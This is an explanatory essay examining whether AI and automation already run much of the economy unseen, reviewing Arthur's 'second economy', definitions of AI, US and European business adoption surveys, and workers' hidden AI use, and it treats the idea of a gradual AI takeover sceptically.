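# How far AI and automation already run the economy out of public view, and whether a gradual takeover has begun

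## What it means to say that AI has changed the economy unseen

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as recognising a face, judging a borrower or drafting a letter. Chatbots like ChatGPT, widely used since late 2022, get most of the public's attention. Long before them, companies used other AI software in trading, lending, fraud checks and warehouses, where customers rarely saw it. Some people conclude that machines already run much of the economy, and a few conclude that a slow takeover by AI has begun. Evidence can help assess both claims, but that requires first deciding what counts as AI and what it would mean for AI to "run" anything.

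### A second economy

The economist W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute made an early version of the argument in *The second economy* (2011). He argued that computers now carried out, among themselves, business processes that had once taken place between people.

His main example is checking in for a flight. Twenty years earlier a passenger handed paper tickets to a clerk, who registered the passenger on a computer, notified the flight and took the luggage. By 2011 the passenger put a card into a machine. Once the machine had recognised the name, computers looked up the flight's status and the passenger's travel history, seat choice and lounge access, and checked the name with the Transportation Security Administration, the US agency that screens travellers. They also sent messages to passport control, foreign immigration services and connecting flights. Programs adjusted the seating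 if the aircraft carried too much weight at the front or back. The boarding pass, receipt and luggage tag came out three or four seconds after the card went in. Freight through the port of Rotterdam had changed similarly. People with clipboards used to check manifests and telephone ahead. By 2011 a gate scanned each shipment by radio and sent it on, and exchanged messages with shippers and depots, which could lead to a change of route.

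Arthur called this economy "autonomous", meaning that people may design it but take no direct part in running it. The definition does not require learning, and a programmer could write most of the check-in sequence as lookups and fixed rules.

He also gave what he called a very rough estimate of its size. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown by some 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies he does not name credited 65 to 100 percent of that growth to digital technology. From these ranges Arthur took 2.4 percent a year as the digital part, assumed it would last, and held the labour force constant, so that output would grow as fast as productivity. Thirty years of growth at 2.4 percent multiplies output by 1.024³⁰, or about 2.04. If output in 1995 is set at 100, digital technology would have added about 104 by 2025, making the second economy about as large as the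 whole physical economy of 1995.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are imprecise. The low end of both ranges (65 percent of 2.5 percent) gives growth of 1.6 percent a year and a second economy of about 62 in 2025. The high end (all of 3 percent) gives about 143. The calculation also starts the second economy at zero in 1995 and assumes that a growth rate Arthur had seen only up to 2011 continued to 2025. A bigger problem is that the estimate measures the output that digital technology adds, not how much of the economy runs without people. An architect who draws twice as fast with design software adds to the total, although she makes every decision herself.

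Six years later Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, moved the emphasis from connection to judgment. Cheap sensors had produced masses of data, and engineers had used it to build programs that associate a pattern of pixels with a cat, say, or a customer's profile with the action "issue a $1.2 million mortgage". Intelligence that used to be in employees' heads had moved into algorithms that businesses could combine like building blocks. Arthur had visited a Chinese company whose phone app lent money to shoppers, a job people used to do. The app sent the shopper's voice to programs that confirmed identity. Other programs searched bank accounts, credit history and a social-media profile, and still others weighed the results. A credit offer appeared on the phone within seconds.

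In the later essay, Arthur also argued that GDP, the total value of priced goods and services, misses free services such as email. He imagined an economy that supplied everything automatically at no cost. Its GDP would be zero because there would be no prices or wages, though everyone would have what they needed. If he is right, productivity statistics measure the second economy poorly, which weakens his earlier estimate for 2025 because it depends on them.

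### Which machines count

The check-in kiosk and the lending app are different sorts of machinery. Four terms help to keep such systems apart:

- Rule-based automation follows steps that people wrote, without learning from data. A program that refuses any loan above five times the applicant's income is an example.
- Machine learning is software whose makers fit its behaviour to data. Old credit-scoring and sales-forecasting models belong here, and so does generative AI.
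- Generative AI produces text, code, images or sound.
- An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human input between the steps.

Someone who counts everything on that list will find "AI" in almost any large company, but counting only agents will turn up much less. Official surveys also have to choose what to count. In a 2019 survey of US firms, the Census Bureau asked about five technologies separately. The Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) gives the definitions, which separate AI from "specialized software", and robots from "dedicated equipment" that carries out one prespecified task. A kiosk's program would probably count as specialized software and its tag printer as dedicated equipment, so an airline could run much of Arthur's second economy and truthfully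 report no AI.

*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses answers from more than 300,000 firms in that survey. Adoption was low, especially for AI and robots. But large firms were more likely to adopt, and the firms using a given technology employed between 12 and 64 percent of US workers, depending on the technology. The survey predates generative AI, so it is now useful mainly for showing how much higher adoption is when measured by workers instead of firms.

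People also disagree about whether particular techniques count as AI. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum z of facts about a borrower, such as income and missed payments, and turns it into a probability of default, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Analysts choose the weights that best fit the record of earlier loans, so this is machine learning in the sense above. Lenders would prefer that it not count as AI. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) described credit scores as mostly the product of traditional, straightforward statistics, and warned that the unsettled definition in the EU's AI Act could disrupt credit scoring. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a year later that departments of the European Commission were still arguing over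 whether logistic regression fell under the act, and that the dispute had held up the official guidelines.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use inference to distinguish AI systems from other software. An AI system infers how to produce its outputs from data or from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only executes rules people wrote does not qualify. The guidelines also exclude "linear or logistic regression methods", while acknowledging that such models can infer. The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a response from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calls this reasoning bizarre, arguing that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant.

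The objection seems right, and the habit behind the guideline is old. Once a technique works reliably, people stop calling it AI, a pattern computer scientists call the AI effect. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Chess is the standard example. Researchers long treated it as a test of machine intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute force. The European Commission now lists a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed formulas as an example of software outside its definition of AI. According to the British magazine Prospect, researchers themselves gradually dropped the term from the late 1980s in favour of narrower ones such as "neural networks",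 and people decided that useful products like handwriting recognition had never been AI.

Counting only systems labelled "AI" will therefore miss older ones. Since chatbots became popular, companies have instead had an incentive to use the label, because it helps them sell their products. Some of any recent rise in reported AI may be old software under a new name.

### Out of whose sight

A system that everyone agrees is AI can still go unnoticed in three ways, each of which affects a count of AI systems differently.

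Behind-the-scenes AI can mean AI that shapes a product, price or decision without the affected customer noticing or being told. A shopper using the Chinese lending app, for example, sees an offer but not the programs that searched her accounts. The company does know about the AI, so an investigator can ask it.

Workers may not tell their employers that they use AI. If an employee drafts a memo with a chatbot and hands it in as her own work, her employer will undercount AI use, and a survey based on the employer's answers will too.

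Or the firm's managers may not know that software they bought contains AI. The US government has a similar problem. Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), says it is "impracticable" to itemise every use inside off-the-shelf products. It lets an agency report each of twenty everyday uses just once, however many of its offices share it. These uses include sorting email, drafting documents, planning a route with a map application and unlocking a phone with a face. A private firm with no duty to publish an inventory has less reason to check whether its accounting software contains AI, and a manager who hasn't checked can't reliably answer a survey question about it.

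### Four measurements of one mortgage

Suppose a couple apply for a mortgage online. A machine-learning program reads the figures from their payslips. A written rule checks the loan against their income. A logistic regression scores them, a generative model drafts the reply, and an underwriter, the employee responsible for the decision, signs it. How much of this process is AI?

Presence is whether the lender uses AI at all, which it does. It would still count as using AI if only one employee had tried the letter-drafting program once.

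Intensity is the share of the work, time or output that involves AI. Three of the five steps involve AI, but the share of staff time might be close to zero if the software takes seconds and the underwriter spends two hours on the file.

Delegated authority is how far the system's output takes effect without a person deciding. The underwriter may weigh the score alongside other documents, or she may confirm a recommendation that the software has already produced. Some lenders could let the software approve the clear cases and send her only the doubtful ones. At the extreme, the couple get an answer that no employee has read. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives credit approvals as a case in which recommendations become decisions. An organisation chart is a poor guide to how much authority a lender has delegated, because an underwriter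 who confirms every recommendation has the formal power to decide but never uses it. US federal policy has wording that can cover such cases. According to another legal summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an AI system is "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effect on, for instance, someone's access to housing or credit.

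Effect is what changed because of the system, such as the answer the couple got, their interest rate, their wait, or the number of underwriters employed. It is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened to the couple without the software. An investigator needs a comparison, such as similar applicants at another lender, or the same lender before it installed the system. A system's effect also need not match its authority. If a lender handed every decision to a model that reproduced its underwriters' old judgments, borrowers would notice nothing, but the underwriters could lose their jobs. A score could also change half the answers at a lender even if a person remained in charge of every file.

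Few records cover all of this. In the federal inventory, agencies report whether a use exists and whether it is high-impact, which bears on authority. OMB lists no field for how many employees use a system or how many cases pass through it. Agencies also describe expected benefits and potential impacts, but there is no field for measured effects.

### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The weak claim is that AI is widespread and mostly unnoticed. Rodney Brooks made it years before ChatGPT, when he directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said in the undated news article *Winning car needs no driver* that AI was everywhere and that "people just don't notice it." Evidence that AI is present is enough to support this claim, but it does little to support a stronger one. If every phone in every federal office had face recognition, AI would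 be present in all of those offices, but nobody's job would necessarily change.

The middle claim is that AI has changed economic outcomes (prices, jobs, output or incomes). Arthur made a similar claim in 2011 about digital technology in general. He reasoned that if productivity rises by 2.4 percent, either the same people produce that much more or fewer people produce the same amount, and he thought both were happening. He also named the loss of work to the second economy as the main cause of downsizing since the mid-1990s, ahead of offshoring. He gave examples (typists, draftsmen, telephone operators, bookkeepers) but no measurement that separates software from other causes, and he was writing soon after a deep recession.

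By 2017 Arthur was answering objections. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that the computer revolution had peaked in the 1990s. Others accepted that jobs were vanishing but expected new ones to replace them, as jobs in car factories had replaced blacksmiths' jobs. Arthur replied that offshoring had destroyed whole industries' worth of jobs without replacement, and that moving work into software was offshoring to a virtual country. Settling the dispute requires evidence rather than analogy, specifically on how employment and pay changed where firms adopted the technology compared with where they did not.

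The strong claim is that people are already losing control through AI. Its most developed form is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Arthur does not go that far. He ended the 2011 essay by writing that how people fare in the new economy is up to them, and in 2017 he expected politics to find new ways to share what the machines produce.

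The strong claim requires that AI hold a lot of delegated authority, but that authority alone does not establish the claim. A lender that lets software approve mortgages keeps control as long as it can take those decisions back. Its ability to do so becomes doubtful once it has dismissed the underwriters who knew how to make them, or once returning to slower human decisions would mean losing its customers to rivals that still use software.

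## What firms report in surveys

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they use AI as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short questionnaire that also covers revenue, hiring and prices. In October 2026 about a quarter of US employers said they used AI. Other surveys give much higher figures, and most of this section is about why.

### The fortnightly question

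The U.S. Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year. The sample excludes farms, railroads, the postal service, investment funds, private households and government.

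Answering is voluntary, and the response rate was around 10 percent over the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 businesses (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). To compensate, the Bureau groups firms by state, sector and three size classes (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more), and gives extra weight to answers from groups that respond less often. This corrects for different response rates between groups, but not for differences within a group between firms that respond and firms that don't. If builders who fill in online forms are also keener on new software than builders who ignore them, the survey overstates AI use.

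If a tenth of sampled firms answer and a quarter of those say yes, the yeses make up 2.5 percent of the sample and the firms that didn't answer make up 90 percent, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 2.5 to 92.5 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the Bureau's published margins of error cover only random sampling error, which for about 20,000 responses is roughly half a percentage point either way. The Bureau acknowledges that it has no direct measure of the other errors. Changes over time are more trustworthy than levels, as long as the same kinds of firm keep answering the same question.

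In the survey of 5–18 October 2026, 24.6 percent of firms said they used AI, 65.8 percent said they did not and 9.6 percent did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Large firms report more use. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99. In every smaller size class, the share was between 21 and 24 percent, and it was slightly higher among firms with 1 to 4 employees than among those with 5 to 19.

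AI use varies even more by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in early May 2026 at 39.7 percent in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, compared with about 14 percent in retail and 19.8 percent overall. The national rate had stayed between 17 and 20 percent since December. It has clearly risen since May, but the Bureau replaced its whole sample in the summer, so some of the rise could come from surveying different firms.

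### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board research note, reports that the adoption rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10 percent.

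Some readers took the last figures under this wording as a sign that the AI boom was faltering. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. Some economists cited in the article thought the question too restrictive, since it is hard to know what a manager understands by using AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau's defenders replied that only the government could reach a representative cross-section of firms. Both could be right, since a survey can have an excellent sample and still ask too narrow a question.

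On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". By the end of the year the rate was about 18 percent. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate rose from around 12 percent in September to around 30 percent in February, according to Willison's figures.

The differences between industries suggest that the change in wording caused most of this increase. Allen finds that reported use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing (7.5 points, from under 5 percent to about 12), but by only 47 percent in professional services (10.6 points, from about 23 percent to 33). A factory that uses AI to write advertisements but not to make parts should have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. Many consultancies would have said yes to both, because the reports they use AI to write are their product.

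But the two series never overlap, because a government shutdown stopped collection for the six weeks before the switch. On the day of the switch, the Bureau also added a long supplement on AI, which may have prompted some firms to think harder about what they use. Real use was growing too, but a rise of about 8 points in a couple of months is hard to explain by growth alone when the figure had risen only 3.9 points in the whole previous year. The change in the question probably explains most of the jump, but nobody can say exactly how much.

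The Bureau next changed its question to comply with Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". From 19 October the Bureau asked firms whether they "use Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the first survey under the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. "No" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 percent, and "yes" barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.2 percent.

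The new name may have confused people. The share answering "do not know" rose by 4.3 points, far too much to be sampling noise, while the 0.4-point fall in "yes" is small enough to be noise. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. If many managers had taken "super intelligence" literally, as a machine cleverer than any human, they would probably have switched to "no", but the share answering "no" fell.

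Another possible explanation is the survey's calendar. The previous sample year ended on 26 July. If the next one began the following day, as in earlier years, the firms that answered from 5 to 18 October were the last panel to receive the questionnaire for the first time, and those that answered from 19 October were the first panel to receive it a second time. The Bureau sends some firms a letter the first time but contacts everyone by email alone from the second time on, which could change who responds. So the name, the panel and the method of contact may all have changed on the same day. The examples of the technology also differ between the two wordings that Willison quotes. The older one mentions machine learning and voice recognition, and the newer one lists uses such as forecasting, pricing and coding.

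IBTimes UK reports that the Bureau has not publicly explained the shift, and its comparison covers only this first wave. Later waves should help separate the causes. If the name confused people, the share answering "do not know" should gradually fall back as each panel sees it again. A better test would compare the October answers with those the same panel gave in the summer, when the question still used the term AI.

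### What the adopters use it for

The supplement that began in November 2025 went to the whole sample over twelve weeks and asked about 15 business functions. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 percent of firms used AI, most commonly in sales and marketing (52 percent of those firms), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). They used it least in production, distribution and sourcing. Most adopters (57 percent) used AI in three functions or fewer.

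The Bureau also asked how workers used generative AI. The most common use was writing or editing, at 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for looking up information or technical help and 47 percent for analysing documents. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that reported AI in a business function. Evidently, employees in some firms had started using AI before the firm adopted it. Other firms used AI in a business function, but their workers did not use it for their tasks.

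Among firms using AI, 66 percent said it only augmented tasks, meaning that it assisted the person doing them. Including firms where AI augmented some tasks and also replaced others or created new ones brings the figure to 91 percent. Of the firms that did replace tasks, 71 percent replaced only a small number. At most 34 percent of users replaced any tasks, and 29 percent of those went beyond a small number. This gives a rough ceiling of about 10 percent of users, or around 2 percent of all US firms, that replaced more than a small number of tasks. AI-related cuts in employment were also rare, at 2 percent of firms.

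*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had put AI into more functions or invested more in reorganising around it. With these factors held constant, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. That would make sense if chatbots help individuals do their work while redesigned processes reduce the number of workers needed. But this is only a correlation, and a firm already planning to shrink has reason to invest in automation anyway.

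The supplement has a large gap on the question of who is in charge, because counts of functions and tasks do not measure how much the software decides. A retailer whose software resets every price overnight and one whose owner asks a chatbot for slogans can both tick "sales and marketing".

### From 18 to 78 percent

In late 2025 anyone who wanted a US adoption rate could choose between several respectable ones. Allen's note compares three surveys.

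| Survey | Who answers | What counts | What the percentage is of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | A representative of the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for one's own job | Workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | Firms, weighted by employees | 54% |
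| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Firms, weighted by employees | 78% |

In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered questions about AI in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

Allen thinks the most important reason the estimates differ is that the surveys weight firms differently. The BTOS counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. The executives' survey gives a firm of 10,000 people a thousand times the weight of a firm of ten, and large firms use AI more.

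This surely explains part of the gap, but probably the smaller part. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Bureau's BTOS answers by employment, the rate rose from 18 to 32 percent. That closes 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS rate and the executives' 78 percent, leaving 46 that something else must explain.

The most likely cause of the gap between the two surveys is the list of seven categories that the executives saw, which included robotics, autonomous vehicles and "data processing using machine learning". A manager who would answer no to a general question about AI may well recognise one of those. Firms with 24 percent of employment, the difference between 78 and 54 percent, reported one of the other technologies but no text generation. Allen adds that BTOS respondents may have learned from the old wording to think only of substantial use, and that senior executives may now feel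 some pressure to say that they use AI. The two surveys may also attract different volunteers. About one in ten BTOS respondents did not know, which is too few to explain much. Only a study that asked the same firms both questions could show how much of the 46-point gap each cause accounts for.

The worker survey suggests another problem, which is that firms underreport their staff's use of AI. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI at work, the firms where this happens should have more than 41 percent of employment, unless everyone in them uses it. The BTOS supplement puts the employment share of such firms at exactly 41 percent. The BTOS leaves out government, but this makes the two populations only a little different. Some staff may be keeping their use of AI from their employers.

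The headline rates are a poor guide to how intensively AI is used. In the population survey, only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. In the executives' survey, the most common answer was up to one hour a week (35 percent), and another 29 percent said between one and five hours.

### The same answers, weighted two ways

Readers can check the effect of weighting by hand by multiplying the BTOS rate for each size class by that class's share of firms (or of employment) and adding up the results. The rates below are Willison's averages to October 2026, and the shares come from Allen's note. The rate for firms with 1 to 49 employees is the unweighted average of the rates for the four smallest classes.

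| Employees | AI use | Share of firms | Contribution | Share of employment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95.0% | 21.4 | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.4 | 56.2% | 22.9 |
| Total | | | 23.0% | | 34.2% |

Twenty-three percent of firms use AI, and those firms have about 34 percent of employees. Firms with at least 250 staff make up less than 1 percent of all firms, so they are almost none of the firms that use AI, but they have two thirds of the employees at those firms.

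The 34 percent is probably too low because the table groups all firms with 250 or more employees together. Over the winter, around 30 percent of these firms reported using AI, yet the Bureau's own employment-weighted rate was 32 percent. An average across size classes can't exceed the rate in the highest class, so the largest firms in the top class must use AI more than those with a few hundred employees.

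The gap used to be wider in relative terms. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found that fewer than 6 percent of 850,000 US firms surveyed in 2018 used any of five AI-related technologies, but weighting by employment raised the figure to just over 18 percent. The employment-weighted rate was then about three times the unweighted one, compared with about one and a half times now. The definitions differ, but cheap chatbots would produce this kind of narrowing, because a three-person firm can use one as easily as a bank can.

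Even the weighted rate measures only presence. If one marketing team in a supermarket chain drafts leaflets with a chatbot, every cashier counts.

### Nine in ten executives see no effect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the largest international survey of this kind in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from central banks, they asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI use and its effects. Overall, 69 percent of firms used AI. The rates were 78 percent in the United States, 71 in the United Kingdom, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper. The most common use was generating text, at 41 percent of firms. Data processing by machine learning and the creation of images or video were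 each reported by about 30 percent.

The paper's US data come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, so its American figure of 78 percent repeats that survey's result and is not independent confirmation. The figure is also weighted by employment, so at least for the United States, "78 percent of firms" means firms with 78 percent of employees.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and 28 percent of them did not use it. Their use had grown by about half since early 2025.

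More than 90 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29 percent. In the February version of the paper, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported that over 80 percent of firms saw no impact on either. These figures are compatible because if just under a tenth of firms saw an effect on jobs and 11 percent saw one on productivity, about 80 percent could have seen neither.

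Executives' reports of "no impact" are good evidence against large effects at most firms up to the end of 2025, but poor evidence about small ones. A chief financial officer knows the payroll and the sales figures, and would notice if AI had emptied a department. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) has a chart with separate bands for effects under 5 percent, so executives could report small effects. But if a department did 2 percent more work with the same people, a chief financial officer might credit good management or not notice the change at all. Nobody asked the executives whether AI had changed what customers paid or whom the firm turned away, so their answers are not evidence about effects on customers.

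The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, while those in Germany and Australia expected 0.9 percent. Sixty percent of firms predicted no effect on productivity, so a minority expecting larger gains raises the average. These forecasts are guesses, and executives and employees disagreed on whether AI would cut or add jobs. American employees, whom the researchers asked the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

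In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15 percent of all respondents had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the AI users, 84 percent reported that it had not changed their workforce, 6 percent had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added some. Owners who sign up for a bank's business course are not typical, which is one reason their adoption rate is more than three times the BTOS figure for small firms.

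### Europe's official rates

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. Use was highest in Denmark (42 percent), Finland (37.8) and Sweden (35) and lowest in Romania (5.2), Poland (8.4) and Bulgaria (8.5), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

National figures for 2026 are much higher. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55 percent of enterprises used AI, up 17 percentage points in one year. Among those with at least 100 employees, the share was 83 percent. In Germany the share rose from 26 to 37 percent, according to Presse Augsburg's *Immer mehr Unternehmen nutzen KI* (2026), citing the federal statistics office. Among German firms with 250 or more employees,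 it was 73 percent.

That last number is nearly twice the BTOS rate for American firms of the same size. *Firm Data on AI* asked executives in both countries the same questions and found the opposite ranking, with the United States 13 points ahead of Germany. Comparing official rates across countries is risky unless the questions match, and these surveys differ. The German office breaks its results down by named technologies, such as speech recognition and text analysis, and a list like that probably helps respondents remember what they use, as it does in the American executives' survey. The BTOS also asks only about the last two weeks.

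The rate is higher still under a broader definition. *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that 42 percent of small and mid-sized European companies in a Eurobarometer poll, an opinion survey for the EU institutions, said they used AI or algorithmic management. Algorithmic management means digital systems that help organise staff and assess their work, with or without AI. The poll also covered who makes the decisions, which business surveys rarely do. Most of the companies said that people did, and only 2 percent described the decisions as fully automated. Companies probably counted a decision as human even if a person simply approved what the software proposed, so 2 percent is a minimum for the share of companies where software makes the decisions in practice.

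### AI that arrives inside other products

A hypothetical florist with four employees receives the BTOS questionnaire. In the last two weeks, her payment company has checked each card transaction with a fraud model, her email provider has filtered out spam, and her bookkeeping program has predicted the category of each expense. All three services could use machine learning, but if she has never opened a chatbot, she will probably answer that her business has not used AI.

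To say yes, she would have to know that the products contain AI, think of it as AI, and regard it as something her business uses rather than something her suppliers do. She may well not know that the products contain AI, because a supplier has little reason to explain how its spam filter works. She might not choose "do not know" either, because she doesn't suspect that she is missing anything.

The Goldman Sachs survey gives some idea of how common built-in AI is among owners who notice it. Of those who used AI, 86 percent used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 54 percent used AI features in software they already had, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Adoption Among Rural Small Business Owners Surges to 80 Percent* (2026). The examples given were QuickBooks AI Agents and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which their makers advertise as AI, whereas a payment company's fraud model has no such label. The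 54 percent also covers only owners who said they used AI, so it leaves out those who use it without knowing.

One remedy is to ask about individual applications instead of the firm as a whole. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) proposes a typology of AI use by application. A survey along those lines could ask which payment, email and accounting products a business relies on. The florist could answer that even if she has no idea how the products work, and researchers could then ask the suppliers what AI, if any, they contain.

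The BTOS figure measures the share of firms that knowingly use something they regard as AI. A broader count that included every spam filter might come close to 100 percent, and it would then no longer distinguish a bank that lets software approve loans from a shop with an email account. But the BTOS figure can't test the claim that AI is widespread and mostly unnoticed, because a firm that hasn't noticed its AI answers no.

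## What workers and consumers do not report or notice

Business surveys miss AI use that staff hide from their managers or that people do not recognise as AI. Researchers have tried to measure both by asking workers and consumers directly, but this works only as far as people are willing and able to answer.

### Hidden and unapproved use at work

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 with jobs, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran online between November 2024 and January 2025. A list of behaviours headed "At your work, how often have you…" included two about secrecy: avoiding revealing the use of AI tools, and presenting AI-generated content as one's own. The headline result is that 57 percent had used AI in such ways.

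The 57 percent figure includes people who answered "rarely". For each of the two behaviours, only about 40 percent answered "sometimes" or more often. Only people who use AI at work seem to have been asked these questions, and 27 percent of employees never use it. If so, the 57 percent equals about 42 percent of all employees, and the 40 percent equals about 29 percent.

The survey items also don't specify from whom respondents hid their AI use. An employee who polishes an email with a chatbot and sends it to a client without mentioning it has avoided revealing her use, even if her manager pays for the chatbot. Nearly a quarter of the working respondents were self-employed or owned a business, so they had no employer to hide it from.

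Unapproved use is just as hard to measure. Seventy percent of AI users at work used free public tools, compared with 42 percent who used tools from their employer (some used both). But free tools are not necessarily forbidden. Only 6 percent of employees reported a ban on generative AI, while 19 percent did not know whether their organisation had a policy. Many people are probably unsure of the rules rather than defying them, since 56 percent had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. Almost half had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool, which is a problem for the company whatever its policy.

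This kind of rule-breaking was most common where employers had banned generative AI (67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may not work. But if only AI users answered the question, the 67 percent figure leaves out employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI. A ban could then stop nine in ten employees from using AI, and about 67 percent of the rest could still report breaking the rules.

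People have reasons to hide their use of AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment with the Money Burning Game, in which players can destroy other players' earnings, and finds that people will punish others for using a language model. Players had to state whether they had used one, but as the paper acknowledges, someone with a real job can simply not mention it. In a survey reported in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026), students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I intend to keep my use of AI tools private" than with statements that people around them supported their use.

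### Asking students about their classmates

People who hide AI use from a boss may also hide it from a researcher. Gillespie and colleagues suspect their figures are too low for this reason, even though the survey was anonymous. Estimates of AI use can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. To explain this gap, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, looked for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

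Researchers asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and about their peers'. Sixty percent said they used AI themselves, but 90 percent believed the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. This method, called indirect questioning, relies on people's willingness to say about others what they are ashamed to say about themselves. If students were honest and well informed, the two figures should match, because every respondent is also somebody's peer.

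Students who deny their own use lower the first figure, and students who overestimate their classmates' use raise the second. Together these errors account for the 30-point gap, but the survey doesn't show how large each one is, so the true share of users could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent.

Students quite likely overestimate how much their classmates use ChatGPT. They see it open on other people's laptops and hear about it constantly, but don't notice when a classmate isn't using it. The Hechinger Report points out that surveys show students also often overestimate how much their peers drink, use drugs and have casual sex.

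The wording could also create a gap even if nobody lied or misjudged anything. If 60 percent of students use AI, then the average student uses it, and everyone who knows this should say so. The second figure would then be 100 percent. According to the University of Chicago's own account, the questions were about how frequently students and their peers use AI. The same problem arises with that wording if students answer by picturing a typical classmate.

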